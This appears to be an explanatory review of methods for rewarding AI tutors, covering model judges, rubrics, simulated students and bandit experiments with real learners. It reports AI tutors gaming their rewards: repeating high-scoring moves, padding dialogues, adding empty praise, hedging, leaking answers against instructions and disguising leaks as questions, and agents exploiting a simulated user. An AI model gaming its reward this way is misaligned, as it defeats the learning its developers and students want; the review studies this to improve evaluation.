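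A little arithmetic shows how much this gap matters. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a model judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.707 with those of eight experienced mathematics tutors. *MMTutorBench* (2025) reports a similar correlation of 0.725 with experts. Suppose that a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with teachers' scores, and that teachers' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with learning. The correlation between the judge's scores and learning could then lie anywhere in the range

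0.7 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.3²))

which runs from −0.47 to 0.89. If the judge knows nothing about learning beyond what it shares with the teachers, the correlation is 0.21, the middle of the range. But if the judge also favours something that teachers ignore and that harms learning, it could be negative. The 0.3 is only an assumption, and measuring the real figure would require giving students comments with different scores and testing them later.

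In the same study, the judge's scores correlated more strongly with those of the eight tutors on how caring a response was (0.87) than on how useful it was (0.62). Training with such a judge would give an AI tutor a clearer signal about warmth than about usefulness.

Even a rubric can end up measuring approval. *bea-jh at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (Roh and Bang, 2025) describes the judge that ranked first in the competition at assessing whether feedback makes the next step clear. The model is instructed to imagine being a student and consider whether it would like more information of the same kind, which is close to asking an imaginary student for an approval rating.

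Few researchers have checked whether highly rated tutoring leads to learning. Of the 88 studies in Adak and colleagues' review, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only ten measured what people learned and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) says that the principles behind its rubric have broad support, but that it is unclear how well the results translate into better learning.

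### How tutors can game a rubric

Even a rubric that accurately describes good feedback can fail once a model is trained on it. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) scored five-activity lesson plans written by an AI tutor on how well choices such as the amount of support suited the learner. The researchers then fine-tuned an openly available model to improve the weakest plans. The average score for those cases rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but blind ratings by 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

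The fine-tuned model had learned to repeat itself. Suppose that, for a beginner, the metric gives direct instruction 0.8, coaching 0.4 and independent work 0.1. A sensible plan might use direct instruction twice, coaching twice and then independent work, for an average of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.5. Using direct instruction all five times averages 0.8. The metric treats the learner as a beginner throughout, so it gives no credit for preparing them to work alone. The educators noticed the repetition. Changing the score to account for the learner's progress reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

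A rubric that scores comments one at a time has the same weakness. If "What did you do first?" scores well, a model can ask it after every mistake. Macina and colleagues' reward model scored replies from three Llama models higher than human teachers' replies more than 60% of the time in short dialogues, but less than half the time in longer ones. They suggest that simple questioning begins to fail as a conversation goes on, and they warn that tutors could learn to exploit their reward model.

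Length is another easy way to gain points. Chang and colleagues' early reinforcement learning raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6, but dialogues grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. More rounds give a tutor more chances to ask questions and prompt reflection, whether or not the student needs them. The researchers responded by sorting scores into bands and taking a little off for each extra round:

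adjusted score = *b* + (*s* − *b*) × 0.98^(extra rounds)

Here *s* is the midpoint of the band, *b* is its lower edge, and the extra rounds are those beyond the shortest completed dialogue on the same problem. A dialogue in the top band (*s* = 0.9, *b* = 0.8) that takes ten extra rounds gets 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.88. This small deduction cannot lower a dialogue's score below its band, but it separates the scores of dialogues of similar quality. With the penalty, the average dialogue fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9 and the overall score rose slightly, although the scores for questioning and adapting to the student fell.

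Encouragement is even easier to add. Adding "Great effort!" to the specific comment on fractions would lower its score from 1.0 to 0.8 under the weights that ignore tone, because the praise is empty, but raise it from 0.5 to 0.9 under the weights that favour tone. In Scarlatos and colleagues' study, GPT-4 judged that all of an untrained Llama 2 model's comments were positive but only 43% diagnosed the error correctly. It judged that 41% of teachers' comments were positive and 82% diagnosed the error correctly. The evidence against threats to self-esteem supports a penalty for hostility, which would be harder to exploit than a bonus for cheerfulness.

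A model can also score well by being vague. Scarlatos and colleagues found that GPT-4 often avoided mistakes by not clearly identifying the pupil's error. Its comments averaged 0.94 on their rubric, while teachers' comments averaged 0.73, though GPT-4 was also the judge and may have favoured its own comments. Judges can learn to hedge too. When Roh and Bang reduced the penalty for confusing "To some extent" with "No", their models began labelling most replies "To some extent".

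Training on a rubric can still help despite these failures. Teachers comparing PEARL's dialogues with those of the model it started from preferred PEARL's 64% of the time and the original's 31%. PEARL may have fared better than the lesson planner partly because its judge scored whole dialogues, so a tutor could gain less by repeating one good move. But its results also show why developers should not rely on the judge they trained with. That judge gave PEARL an average of 92.9 and GPT-5.1 an average of 91.8. A separate model scored GPT-5.1 higher, by 85.7 to 84.2, and teachers preferred GPT-5.1's dialogues 52% of the time and PEARL's 38%.

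## Training on the success of simulated students

A comment can earn full marks on a rubric and still leave a student with no idea what to do. Developers can instead reward a comment based on what a simulated student does after receiving it. A simulated student is a language model that plays a student or predicts what one would do. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 14 used simulated students.

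### Rewarding the next answer

The mathematics tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained in 2025 learned from pairs of messages. At each point in a dialogue, the researchers collected one message from a human tutor and others from three language models of differing ability, so that there would be weak messages as well as strong ones. They scored each message as

*s* = λ*y* + (1 − λ)*r*

Here *y* is the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct, *r* is GPT-4o's rubric score converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers normally used λ = 0.5. They paired two messages for training only if their scores differed by more than 0.1, because a smaller gap might be noise.

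In one of their examples, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. A student correctly works out that each dozen sells for $60 but calls this the profit, forgetting to subtract the $50 Chloe paid. The table shows three possible replies and their combined scores for λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Rubric score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
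| Human tutor: reminds the student that the strawberries cost money and says to try again | 0.33 | 4 out of 10 | about 0.35 |
| GPT-4o: works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total | 0.59 | 10 out of 10 | 0.80 |
| Trained tutor: asks for half of $50, the cost of half a dozen | 0.84 | 10 out of 10 | 0.92 |

The rubric does not distinguish between the last two replies, but the predicted answers do. The gap of about 0.12 would be enough to make the replies a training pair, with the trained tutor's reply as the better one.

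That reply has an advantage over GPT-4o's, which gives away half the solution and then asks for several steps at once. But the student's mistake was forgetting to subtract the cost, and a correct answer to the trained tutor would show only that the student can halve 50. Scarlatos and colleagues found that the tutor raised its predicted success mainly by asking for smaller, more concrete steps. Breaking a problem into steps is a good way to teach. However, the easiest way to get a correct next answer is to ask an easy question, so a tutor trained hard enough on this reward could end up asking questions that teach nothing.

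The trained tutor's average predicted success on the test dialogues was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for human tutors. The predictor that produced the tutor's score had also supplied its training signal, so the test shows that the tutor learned to get high scores from the predictor, as it was trained to do. Errors in the predictor could have inflated the tutor's score.

The predictor makes errors. Given one point in a dialogue where the student went on to answer correctly and another where the student did not, it assigns the higher probability of a correct answer to the first about 76% of the time. Scarlatos and colleagues took the dialogues from MathDial, a collection in which crowd workers act as tutors and GPT-3.5 simulates the students. A high score therefore means that one model predicts a correct next answer from another model simulating a student.

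As a small human check, two university students ranked replies from the trained tutor, GPT-4o and a human tutor at 50 points in the dialogues, judging how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer. The trained tutor did best, with an average rank of 1.75, compared with 2.13 for GPT-4o and 2.12 for the human tutors. But the two students hardly agreed with each other, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Their average agreement with the predictor was 0.08. If people cannot agree on which message will help, their opinions are a poor way to check the predictor, and researchers need to see what real students do.

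### Rewarding the whole dialogue

A student's next answer may be correct more because of the question than because the student has made progress. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) instead tested the simulated student on the entire problem after the dialogue. The tutor and simulated student were both small, openly available language models, which discussed a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. The simulated student then tried the problem several times, and the share of correct answers, *r*_sol, was the main part of the reward.

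Another model judged the dialogue for answer leakage and for helpfulness, twice each. If all these judgements were favourable, *r*_ped was 1. If any was unfavourable, it was 0. The full reward was

*r* = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1)λ

A dialogue's reward is its solve rate, minus λ if the dialogue is rejected. A larger λ here gives more weight to teaching quality, unlike in Scarlatos and colleagues' formula.

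Suppose the simulated student makes eight attempts after each of two dialogues. In the first, the tutor leaked the answer, the judges rejected the dialogue, and the student got 7/8 right. In the second, the tutor gave only hints, the judges accepted the dialogue, and the student got 5/8 right. With a penalty of λ for rejection, the leaking tutor earns 0.875 − λ and the hinting tutor earns 0.625, so the hinting tutor earns more once λ exceeds 0.25. At λ = 0.5, the leaking tutor earns 0.375. Because a solve rate cannot exceed 1, any λ above 1 guarantees that every accepted dialogue earns more than every rejected one.

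For each problem, the researchers generated eight dialogues and compared their rewards. Training made the tutor's messages more likely if they came from dialogues with above-average rewards, and less likely if they came from dialogues with below-average rewards. The researchers had 10,000 problems available for training and tested the tutors on another 500. In the test, they used a leakage judge from a different model family than the training judge, which made it harder for a tutor to score well by exploiting the training judge.

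| Tutor | Increase in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judgements alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

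Without a penalty for giving away the answer, the tutor did so in nine dialogues out of ten, against its instructions. This is a simple case of proxy gaming. The developers wanted a student who could solve the problem, but the reward measured whether the student produced the right number, and the tutor could raise it most quickly by supplying that number.

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut leakage by 64 percentage points but lowered the gain in solve rate by only about 5 points. Perhaps the simulated student could do nearly as well with hints. The tutor may also have leaked answers in ways the judges missed. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors with little or no penalty sometimes offered fragments of the answer as questions, such as "2+3=?", which look like guidance but leave the student only a sum to do.

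A larger penalty did not always reduce leakage. With λ = 1, the tutor leaked in 18.4% of dialogues, more than with λ = 0.75. Even at λ = 1.5, where a leak that the training judge noticed could never increase the total reward, the tutor still leaked in about one dialogue in twenty. Some leaks must therefore have come from imperfect training or differences between the two judges, and a larger penalty would not necessarily prevent them.

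LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model, had the best score for teaching quality but raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that it gives too little direct help to students who need it. But the simulated student may have been worse than a person at using good questions. The quality score is also uncertain because it came from MathTutorBench's reward model, which had proved unreliable on whole dialogues. A trial with human students could show whether LearnLM gives too little help or the simulation underestimates how well it teaches.

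### Why a solved problem is not evidence of learning

When the simulated student tries the problem again, the whole dialogue is still in its input. The dialogue has not changed the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so without the dialogue its chance of solving the problem would be exactly what it was before. The final test therefore measures performance with help rather than learning, as an exam would if the student could keep the tutor's messages open on the desk.

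*TutorGym* (2025), which presents a system for testing models as tutors and as students, similarly argues that models that improve after seeing examples are not really learning, because the examples make no permanent change to them. The paper suggests that the examples in its tests mostly showed the model where to enter answers and in what order, and did not teach it new mathematics. Yet the model's error rate fell in a way that resembled a human learning curve, so a realistic curve is weak evidence that a simulated student learns as people do.

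Simulated students also start out knowing too much. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues chose problems that their student model already solved in 1% to 60% of attempts. A hint may have been enough to steer it toward a method it knew, while a pupil who had never seen the method would have needed an explanation. A tutor that trains only with such students gets little practice at teaching something new.

Developers train language models to know as much as possible and correct their own mistakes, then ask them to behave like someone who knows little and keeps making the same mistake. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox. A model can't forget on request what it knows. It may make errors that look like a beginner's but make them inconsistently, whereas a pupil who thinks you add fractions by adding the tops and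 adding the bottoms will usually do so on every similar problem.

Yuan and colleagues also separate simulating performance from simulating learning. To simulate performance, a model only has to make realistic mistakes on the right proportion of questions. That is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how hard an exam question is. To simulate learning, it also has to acquire skills, forget them and respond differently to different kinds of help. Training a tutor requires simulated learning, because the tutor's job is to change the student.

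Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning better. A developer could partly address this by following each dialogue with a new problem that needs the same method, so that giving away the first answer would no longer help. But a tutor could still write out the whole method, and the simulated student could follow it line by line.

### Simulated revisions of essays

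Essays test the approach differently because they have no single correct answer to leak. *Closing the Loop* (Nair, Tan et al., 2024) trained a model called PROF to give feedback on an economics assignment at the University of Michigan. Students wrote a letter about the effects of raising the minimum wage, received comments from three classmates and revised their work. The researchers collected 363 sets of drafts, comments and revisions.

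They used 291 of these sets to train one small model to write comments like the classmates' and another to revise an essay in response to comments. The training then had four steps:

1. The feedback model wrote several comments on each essay.
2. The simulated student revised the essay once for each comment.
3. GPT-4 marked the revised essays using the course's own marking criteria.
4. The comments that led to the best and worst revisions became a pair for DPO.

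The main advantage of this method over a rubric for comments is that the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what good feedback looks like. They could leave open whether to explain errors or how much to praise, and judge the feedback by the quality of the revised essay.

Over three rounds of training, the comments contained less praise and, generally, more suggested solutions. The decline in praise agrees with Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, although nobody had programmed the model to avoid praise. But a simulated student has no feelings that praise could affect, so PROF may have dropped praise only because it gave the student nothing to change in the essay.

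The essays themselves barely improved. Nair and colleagues tested the comments with a second simulated student, based on GPT-3.5. Its revisions scored an average of 79.4 out of 100 with comments from the model that only imitated classmates, and 77.0 with comments from GPT-4. With comments from the best version of PROF, they scored 80.0 after one round, but no version beat 79.4 after three rounds.

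When a model judge rated the comments for teaching quality, the ranking was almost the opposite. The model that imitated classmates scored only 63.1, while GPT-4 scored 72.5 and PROF 72.4. Nair and colleagues suggest that the classmates' style did well on revisions because it stated explicitly what to change, which made revising easier but left less for the student to work out. The mathematics dialogues showed the same conflict.

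### Comparisons with real students

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examined how realistic simulated students are. The researchers used online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on mathematics questions. They showed models each chat up to a certain point, asked them to write the pupil's next message, and compared it with the real one.

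| Simulated student | Same kind of message as the pupil | Same error, when the pupil made one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, also given a summary of how the pupil behaved in the chat | 51% | 18.7% |
| Small model trained on real chats | 67% | 6.6% |
| Same model after further training with DPO | 68% | 5.3% |

The trained models were better at kinds of message such as answering a question, asking for information and acknowledging the tutor, and they sounded more like pupils. Real messages averaged about four words, while those from one prompted version of GPT-4.1 averaged eleven. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", but a prompted model replied in a full sentence with a dash.

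None of the models reproduced the pupils' mistakes well. Even with a summary that revealed how the pupil had behaved, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one error in five. Prompted models mostly gave correct answers. Even the best possible simulator might score below 100%, because a real pupil might not make the same mistake twice, and nobody knows the highest achievable score. Still, a tutor trained on these simulated students would get little practice correcting the mistakes that real pupils make.

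*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) found the same problem in reading tests. Models told to answer like Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds got nearly everything right, while real pupils averaged about 69%. More capable models were less realistic, and random guessing matched the pupils' spread of scores better than the leading models did. Better general-purpose models will therefore not necessarily make better simulated students.

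*SimulatorArena* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. It tested simulated users with 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When the simulators had profiles of the users they were imitating, their evaluations had a correlation of over 0.7 with people's ratings, at 3% of the cost of asking people. Simulated users could therefore help predict which assistant people will prefer. But their evaluations were compared with ratings, so a developer who used such a simulator as a reward would again be training on predicted approval.

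An unrealistic simulator could still train a good tutor, because training depends on which comment does better, not on the exact success rates. Suppose that 60% of real students can solve a new problem after a hint, compared with 50% after a full correction. The table shows two simulators that get these figures wrong.

| | After a hint | After a full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 60% | 50% |
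| Simulator A | 95% | 90% |
| Simulator B | 55% | 65% |

Simulator A succeeds far more often than real students do, but it would correctly train the tutor to give the hint, whereas Simulator B, whose figures are much closer to the real ones, would train it to give the correction. A simulator with unrealistically high scores can therefore still be useful, although the tutor learns nothing from one that succeeds after every comment.

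Adak and colleagues use the term "interventional fidelity" for how closely simulated students' responses to different kinds of teaching match those of real students. Comparing simulated messages with real chats does not test this, because each real student received only one of the replies the tutor could have given. Researchers would have to give different comments to randomly chosen groups of real students, test them later and check whether the simulator had predicted which group would do better. A simulator that passed for one kind of comment might still fail for another. Adak and colleagues warn, for example, that a simulator that correctly ranks questions by difficulty may be useless for judging a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

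### Fitting simulators to individual learners

One way to make simulated students more realistic is to train them on the records of particular people. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. Most people leave too few records to train a model from scratch, so the researchers first trained a general simulator for each subject on many learners' records, then adapted a copy to each of the 60 people.

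They measured the simulator's fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well the simulator matches what the person did without help, such as the chess move they played or the answer they chose. Responsiveness is how often the simulator corrects a wrong response after reading a tutor's guidance. For English writing, the measures instead compare error patterns and corrections to specific phrases. All scores run from 0 to 1.

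| | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim's gain in fidelity was large in chess but small in the other subjects. Even in chess, Maia2, a model that predicts moves from a player's rating, had already reached a fidelity of 0.45. In one position where three players of similar strength each chose a different move, Maia2 predicted the same move for all of them, while StudentSim predicted all three correctly.

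The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues counted a response as successful if it matched the correct answer, not if it matched what the real person did after reading the guidance. A simulator that understood and accepted every comment would get a perfect score, though no real class behaves that way. A language model also wrote the guidance for chess and mathematics. A score of 0.91 therefore shows that the simulator is easy to teach, perhaps much easier than the players it imitates. Neagu and colleagues found that students often don't follow a chatbot's hints, and training on such willing simulated students would do little to prepare a tutor for that.

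Yang and colleagues then used the general chess simulator to train a tutor. The tutor received a position and a player's mistake, and wrote guidance. The simulator then chose a new move, and a chess engine measured how much better it was. Eight competitive players rated the comments without knowing which tutor had written each one.

| Tutor | Comments without a misleading factual error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
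|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The better student model may not explain all of StudentSim's advantage, because its reward had two parts that the reward based on GPT-5.4 lacked. One scored whether the comment followed the intended teaching style, and the other penalised mistakes in describing the board. StudentSim's clearest gains were in personalisation and factual accuracy, which these parts directly encouraged, while the gain in the quality of guidance was smaller. Yang and colleagues reply that the extra parts work by reading StudentSim's internal activity, which is not possible with a closed model such as GPT-5.4. That is a good practical reason to train one's own simulator, but it doesn't show how much the simulated moves contributed to the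 gains.

The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that rewarding a simulated student's success is not enough. A player could switch from a bad move to a good one after an explanation that names the wrong square, so rewarding only the move does little to discourage false explanations. The human raters caught such errors, but they were judging comments, and nobody tested whether the guidance improved anyone's chess.

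### When tutors adapt to the simulator

A tutor trained on one simulated student can learn that student's habits instead of how to teach. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. The agents learned to phrase questions in ways that reliably got favourable replies from the model simulating the user. Their rewards rose, but they became worse at the tasks. Making the simulated user's replies more varied reduced the problem, though the researchers consider this only a first step.

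To guard against this, Nair and colleagues tested PROF with a different simulated student from the one they had trained it on. But the amount of direct help in PROF's comments still depended partly on the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is and has nothing to do with what students need. At a low temperature, the simulated student changed little in its essays, and PROF learned to offer many more solutions, especially for particular sentences and paragraphs. At a high temperature, the student made many changes that nobody had suggested, and PROF added fewer solutions. In a check of ten essays, real students followed more of the advice than any version of the simulator did.

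A Stanford course project found a similar dependence in a tutor that chooses practice questions about personal finance. The project compared a reward based on quiz results with one based on a model judge's preferences between whole practice sessions. With two of the three kinds of simulated learner, the preference reward led the tutor to cover more topics and produced better quiz results than the quiz reward did. With the third, it led the tutor to cover fewer topics. The project used no real learners, so it cannot show which reward teaches better, only that the answer can change with the simulator.

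Developers can reduce these risks by training with several simulators and keeping another for testing. This helps only with faults the simulators do not share. If every simulated student can reread the tutor's messages during the final test, a tutor that writes out the method will do well with all of them.

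## Using real learners' progress as the reward

Developers can avoid the faults of simulated students by training the system on real learners' progress. The system gives learners different comments partly at random, records how well they do afterwards, and gradually uses the more successful comments more often. Because chance decides who gets which comment, a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the comments.

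### Choosing comments by their results

Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines who can learn what each one pays only by playing it. Each version of a comment is a machine, and the student's later result is the payout. The system has to divide its choices between versions it has little data on and the one with the best results so far.

*Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) describes a common solution called Thompson sampling. The system keeps a range of plausible success rates for each version. When a student needs help, it draws a rate at random from each range and shows the version with the highest draw. It then uses the student's result on the next task to update that version's range.

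Suppose 6 of the 10 students who saw hint A solved the next problem alone, compared with 4 of the 10 who saw hint B. If the system began by treating all success rates as equally likely, it would now show hint A about 80% of the time. If each hint had been shown to 100 students, with 60 successes for A and 40 for B, it would show hint A more than 99% of the time. The system therefore keeps testing the weaker-looking hint while it has little data, and shows it to few students later.

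This efficiency makes the results harder to interpret. If a good hint happens to do badly at first, students may see it so rarely afterward that its estimated success rate stays too low for a long time. *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (2021) cites theoretical work showing that adaptive assignment can bias estimated averages. Developers can reduce the problem by assigning hints at random to the first students, or to some students throughout. Thompson sampling also works best when success rates are stable, but students improve during a course, and an updated language model may write different comments from the same instructions.

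The algorithm will optimize for whatever developers use as the reward, including approval. AXIS, a system from 2016, used a bandit algorithm to choose which student-written explanations to show other students. According to *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), its reward combined students' ratings with their later success on similar problems. An explanation could therefore be shown more often partly because students liked it.

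### Which outcome to reward

| Outcome | What it captures | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at the same question | Whether the student can use the comment now | Within minutes | Giving away the answer looks like success |
| First attempt at the next question | Immediate benefit without further help | Within minutes | Depends on which question comes next |
| Unaided test on the same material | Retention | Days or weeks | Some students never take it |
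| Unaided test on a new kind of task | Transfer | Days to months | A good test is hard to write |
| Results in a later course | Lasting usefulness | Months or years | Many other things affect the result |

In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) had to choose which outcome to optimize in the practice system of CK-12, a US non-profit that offers free science courses. When a student answers a question wrongly, the system shows help such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, and the student tries again. Experts wrote several pieces of help for most questions. For several months the system chose among them at random, more than 23.8 million times for about a million students.

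CK-12's designers wanted to increase knowledge and engagement, but the system could record only what students did on the website. The researchers worked with the designers to list seven measures, including the outcomes in the first two rows of the table, completion of the practice session and students' confidence at the end of it. They found that the most effective help for the second attempt was not always the most effective for later questions.

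Some kinds of help can raise success on the second attempt without teaching anything, such as showing the first letter of the answer or removing a wrong option from a multiple-choice question. After one wrong answer to a four-option question, a student who guesses among the remaining options has a one in three chance of being right. Removing another wrong option raises that to one in two.

The researchers' combined reward was

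reward = 0.4 × (second attempt correct) + 0.6 × (estimated ability)

The ability estimate uses the student's first attempts at all questions in the lesson. A hint that raises second-attempt success by 10 percentage points but leaves the ability estimate unchanged adds 0.04 to the average reward. One that raises the estimate by 0.1 but doesn't change second-attempt success adds 0.06.

The ability estimate varied so much between students that choosing help by this reward often failed. It also included answers students had given before they saw the hint, which the hint could not have affected. Second-attempt results were a shallower measure of learning but a more precise one, and for the average question, choosing the help with the best second-attempt results was the most reliable way to raise the broader measures too. The researchers therefore used the combined reward only when the highest-scoring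 help was significantly better by that measure, and otherwise used second-attempt results.

In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, the trained system produced significantly better outcomes than randomly chosen help. This is good evidence that a system can learn from students' results. But random help is a weak baseline, since a teacher would presumably do better than chance. The test also did not measure retention, because each outcome came from the same session as the help.

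### Rewarding progress through a course

Bassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, came closer to rewarding learning itself. Their system assigned activities in an online linear algebra course, and the trial enrolled 1,987 Amazon employees. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was based on the difference between each learner's scores on tests before and after the course. The system compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities when the researchers considered learning gains, the number of assignments and drop-out together.

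The five-month Taipei course that Chung and colleagues ran used a less direct reward. From its running estimate of a student's mastery, their algorithm worked out which of four difficulty levels, numbered 0 to 3, suited the student, using thresholds the researchers had set by hand after a pilot. The reward for each problem was

reward = 1 − 0.25 × |chosen level − suitable level|

Giving a level 3 problem to a student who is ready for level 1 earns a reward of 0.5. The formula reflects the theory that people learn best from work just beyond their current ability, and it doesn't include a test score.

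Even this reward was open to proxy gaming. When Chung and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on it in simulation, the algorithm always chose the hardest level. This is probably because their formulas assume that harder problems teach more, so the fastest simulated learner counts as ready for another level 3 problem after just one. Before any penalty for starting too hard, always choosing level 3 would earn about 95% of the maximum reward for that learner over 15 problems. The researchers had to add a larger penalty for hard problems at the start. With real students, they instead used a method that planned ahead from its estimates.

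Students with the adaptive sequence averaged 35.5 points on the exam, compared with 31.8 for those given problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). The difference between these effects was not quite statistically significant. The adaptive and fixed-order groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. This extra effort statistically accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but it may not have been the cause, because the researchers did not assign effort at random.

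The main result also depends on leaving out 154 final-year students, an exclusion that was not in the registered plan. Chung and colleagues had a plausible reason, since delays meant the algorithm ran for only about half of these students' shortened course. With these students included, the effect falls to about 0.12 and is no longer statistically significant. All the students were volunteers, as The Hechinger Report notes, so the approach might work differently in a compulsory class.

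Earlier trials of adaptive practice had mixed results. Chung and colleagues list 31 comparisons, which they gathered from a 2019 review by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill and a search for later work. Adaptive practice had a significant benefit in 14 of them and no significant benefit in 12. The other five had mixed results or found a benefit only under some conditions. Chung and colleagues point out that many of the successes used a weak comparison such as random order, included extras such as teacher training, or measured time or completion instead of learning.

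### How many learners a comparison takes

Suppose a developer wants to compare two feedback policies, such as giving hints first and explaining errors straight away. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of learners needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference quadruples the number of learners needed. The last column of the table shows how many learners a developer would need with a pre-test whose scores correlate at 0.7 with the final scores.

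| True difference (*d*) | Learners per group | With a good pre-test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 3,199 |

Without a pre-test, detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 in one comparison takes 784 exam scores, slightly more than Chung and colleagues analysed after five months in ten schools. Ratings arrive much faster. A tutor that writes 100,000 comments a day and gets ratings on 1% of them would collect that many ratings in less than a day. Han and colleagues had a million examples for their model of heart reactions, even though users reacted to only about 0.1% of messages.

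Chung and colleagues also randomly gave students one of three versions of the chatbot. One encouraged students to discover ideas for themselves, another emphasised structured practice with immediate feedback, and the third acted as a learning companion. Exam results did not differ significantly between the versions. But judging by the standard errors, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so one version could have been usefully better without the researchers noticing. All three also followed the same rules against giving direct answers, which made them more alike.

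Schmucker and colleagues required at least 100 observations for each piece of help they evaluated, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. They describe an earlier bandit experiment by Prihar and colleagues that covered 2,923 questions but averaged only 6.5 observations for each piece of help. With so few observations, even a difference of 1.5 standard deviations could easily go undetected, and the bandit did only slightly better than random choice.

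A bandit algorithm doesn't need as much certainty as a scientific paper, because choosing the wrong hint does little harm when two are almost equally good. Developers can also concentrate on common mistakes. In CK-12's biology course, 80% of wrong answers came from 15.4% of the questions, so improving the help on those questions would reach most students who needed it.

Pre-tests reduce the number of learners needed because they explain part of the variation in final scores. If the correlation between pre-test and final scores is *r*, the number needed falls from *n* to *n* × (1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.7, this is 51% of *n*. Chung and colleagues had no test of programming skill at the start, only a survey about students' backgrounds. Together with students' schools and year groups, the survey explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. Adjusting for these factors reduced the standard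 error from 0.072 to 0.067, about the same reduction as adding 15% more students.

A predictive model can serve the same purpose by combining a student's earlier answers, working speed and past grades into an expected score. The formula still applies, with *r* now the correlation between expected and actual scores. The model must use only information from before the student received the new feedback, because adjusting for later answers could remove part of the benefit the developer is trying to measure.

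Developers could also get the reward sooner by training a model to predict students' results on a delayed test from early signs, but the reward would then be a proxy again. Chung and colleagues found that the number of serious attempts students needed explained 14% of the variation in their learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of attempts. Serious attempts are therefore the better early sign, but a comment could still change how many attempts students make without changing what they learn.

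### Dividing credit among many comments

If a better feedback policy raises final exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and each of 100 comments contributes equally, one comment contributes 0.002 standard deviations. By the same formula, detecting that effect would take about 3.9 million learners in each group.

One solution is to assign each student a single feedback policy for the whole term and compare final scores. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 this way takes 392 learners per group, and the comparison shows only which policy is better, not which comments caused the difference.

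A second approach is to assign every comment at random and look at what happens soon afterwards, as CK-12 did with its hints. A student may see several hints in a session, all of which affect the result. But because each hint is chosen at random, the others add noise without favouring any version being compared.

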